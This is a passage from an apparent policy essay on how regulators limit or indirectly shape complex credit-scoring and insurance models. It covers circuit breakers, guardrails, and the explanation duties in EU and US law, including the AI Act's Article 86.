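Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest allowing complex models only for certain categories of risk. Basel III set a precedent by withdrawing the most advanced modelling options for some categories. For models that fall slightly short of the usual standard of explainability, they suggest a circuit breaker that automatically halts the model in extreme or unexpected conditions. A lender might set one to trip if refusals doubled within a day. This would catch a sudden failure, but not a model that had been consistently unfair since launch.

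An insurer could use a complex system only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model, according to a summary of guidance from insurance supervisors. The complex system could then flag a premium that looked wrong but never set one. If an insurer can't be confident in a system under new conditions, it should make sure the system fails safely or hands over to a person.

Where explanation falls short, the same guidance recommends guardrails, and it gives "enhanced data management" as an example. Better data may well make a system more reliable, but they aren't a firm barrier, because they don't rule out any particular output. An insurer that reports having guardrails should therefore have to say what they prevent.

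### Does a duty to explain limit systems indirectly?

The duties to explain in EU and US law don't require anyone to change a model, but they might lead to changes. Firms could choose simpler models because those are easier to explain. People who learn the reasons for a decision could also contest it, and enough complaints might persuade a firm to change its model.

Koklev says that the GDPR and banking rules create strong incentives for more interpretable models, but doesn't measure their effect. There are some signs of one. FICO gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe poor explainability as an obstacle to adopting AI, and report that financial firms mostly use AI for internal tasks and are cautious about using it for critical ones, though firms could have other reasons for caution, such as fear of costly errors. Some supervisors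 already worry that overly strict explainability requirements could hold back useful innovation, which suggests they expect an effect.

Many firms, however, seem to have responded to the demand for explanations by keeping their complicated models and adding an explanation tool. US lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusals since the 1970s, yet examiners recently found car lenders using models with more than a thousand inputs. At least one large bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, has used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit risk. In the 2024 survey by British regulators, SHAP and measures of feature importance were the most common explanation methods.

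The effect probably depends on how demanding the duty is. A lender can meet a loose duty with a list of SHAP values. A duty to provide explanations that narrow down what the model could be doing would be much harder to meet, since standard methods do this only if the model satisfies certain restrictions or the provider adds a guarantee. The strictest version is the Emirati standard that bars banks from using third-party models they don't fully understand, which amounts to a restriction on use. EU lawmakers considered an intermediate duty. Witzel and colleagues quote a 2023 amendment to the draft AI Act that would have required providers to use all available technical means to make a system's output interpretable. Article 13 as adopted doesn't contain that wording.

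There is less evidence that complaints change models. Even the Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case did not require the scoring company to change its formula. A successful complaint usually corrects one person's data or reverses one decision. A firm has more reason to change the model when many people complain about the same factor, but most applicants never see one another's letters. Explanations may also reduce complaints. A simple explanation can make a biased decision seem fairer, and a bank can often choose the explanation least likely to provoke an objection.

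Researchers will be able to look for both effects in the EU after 2 December 2027, when refused borrowers can start to use Article 86. They could record which models lenders used before and after that date, and how often lenders changed a model after complaints. But Articles 9, 14 and 15 start to apply to credit scoring on the same day, so it will be hard to tell which duty caused any change.
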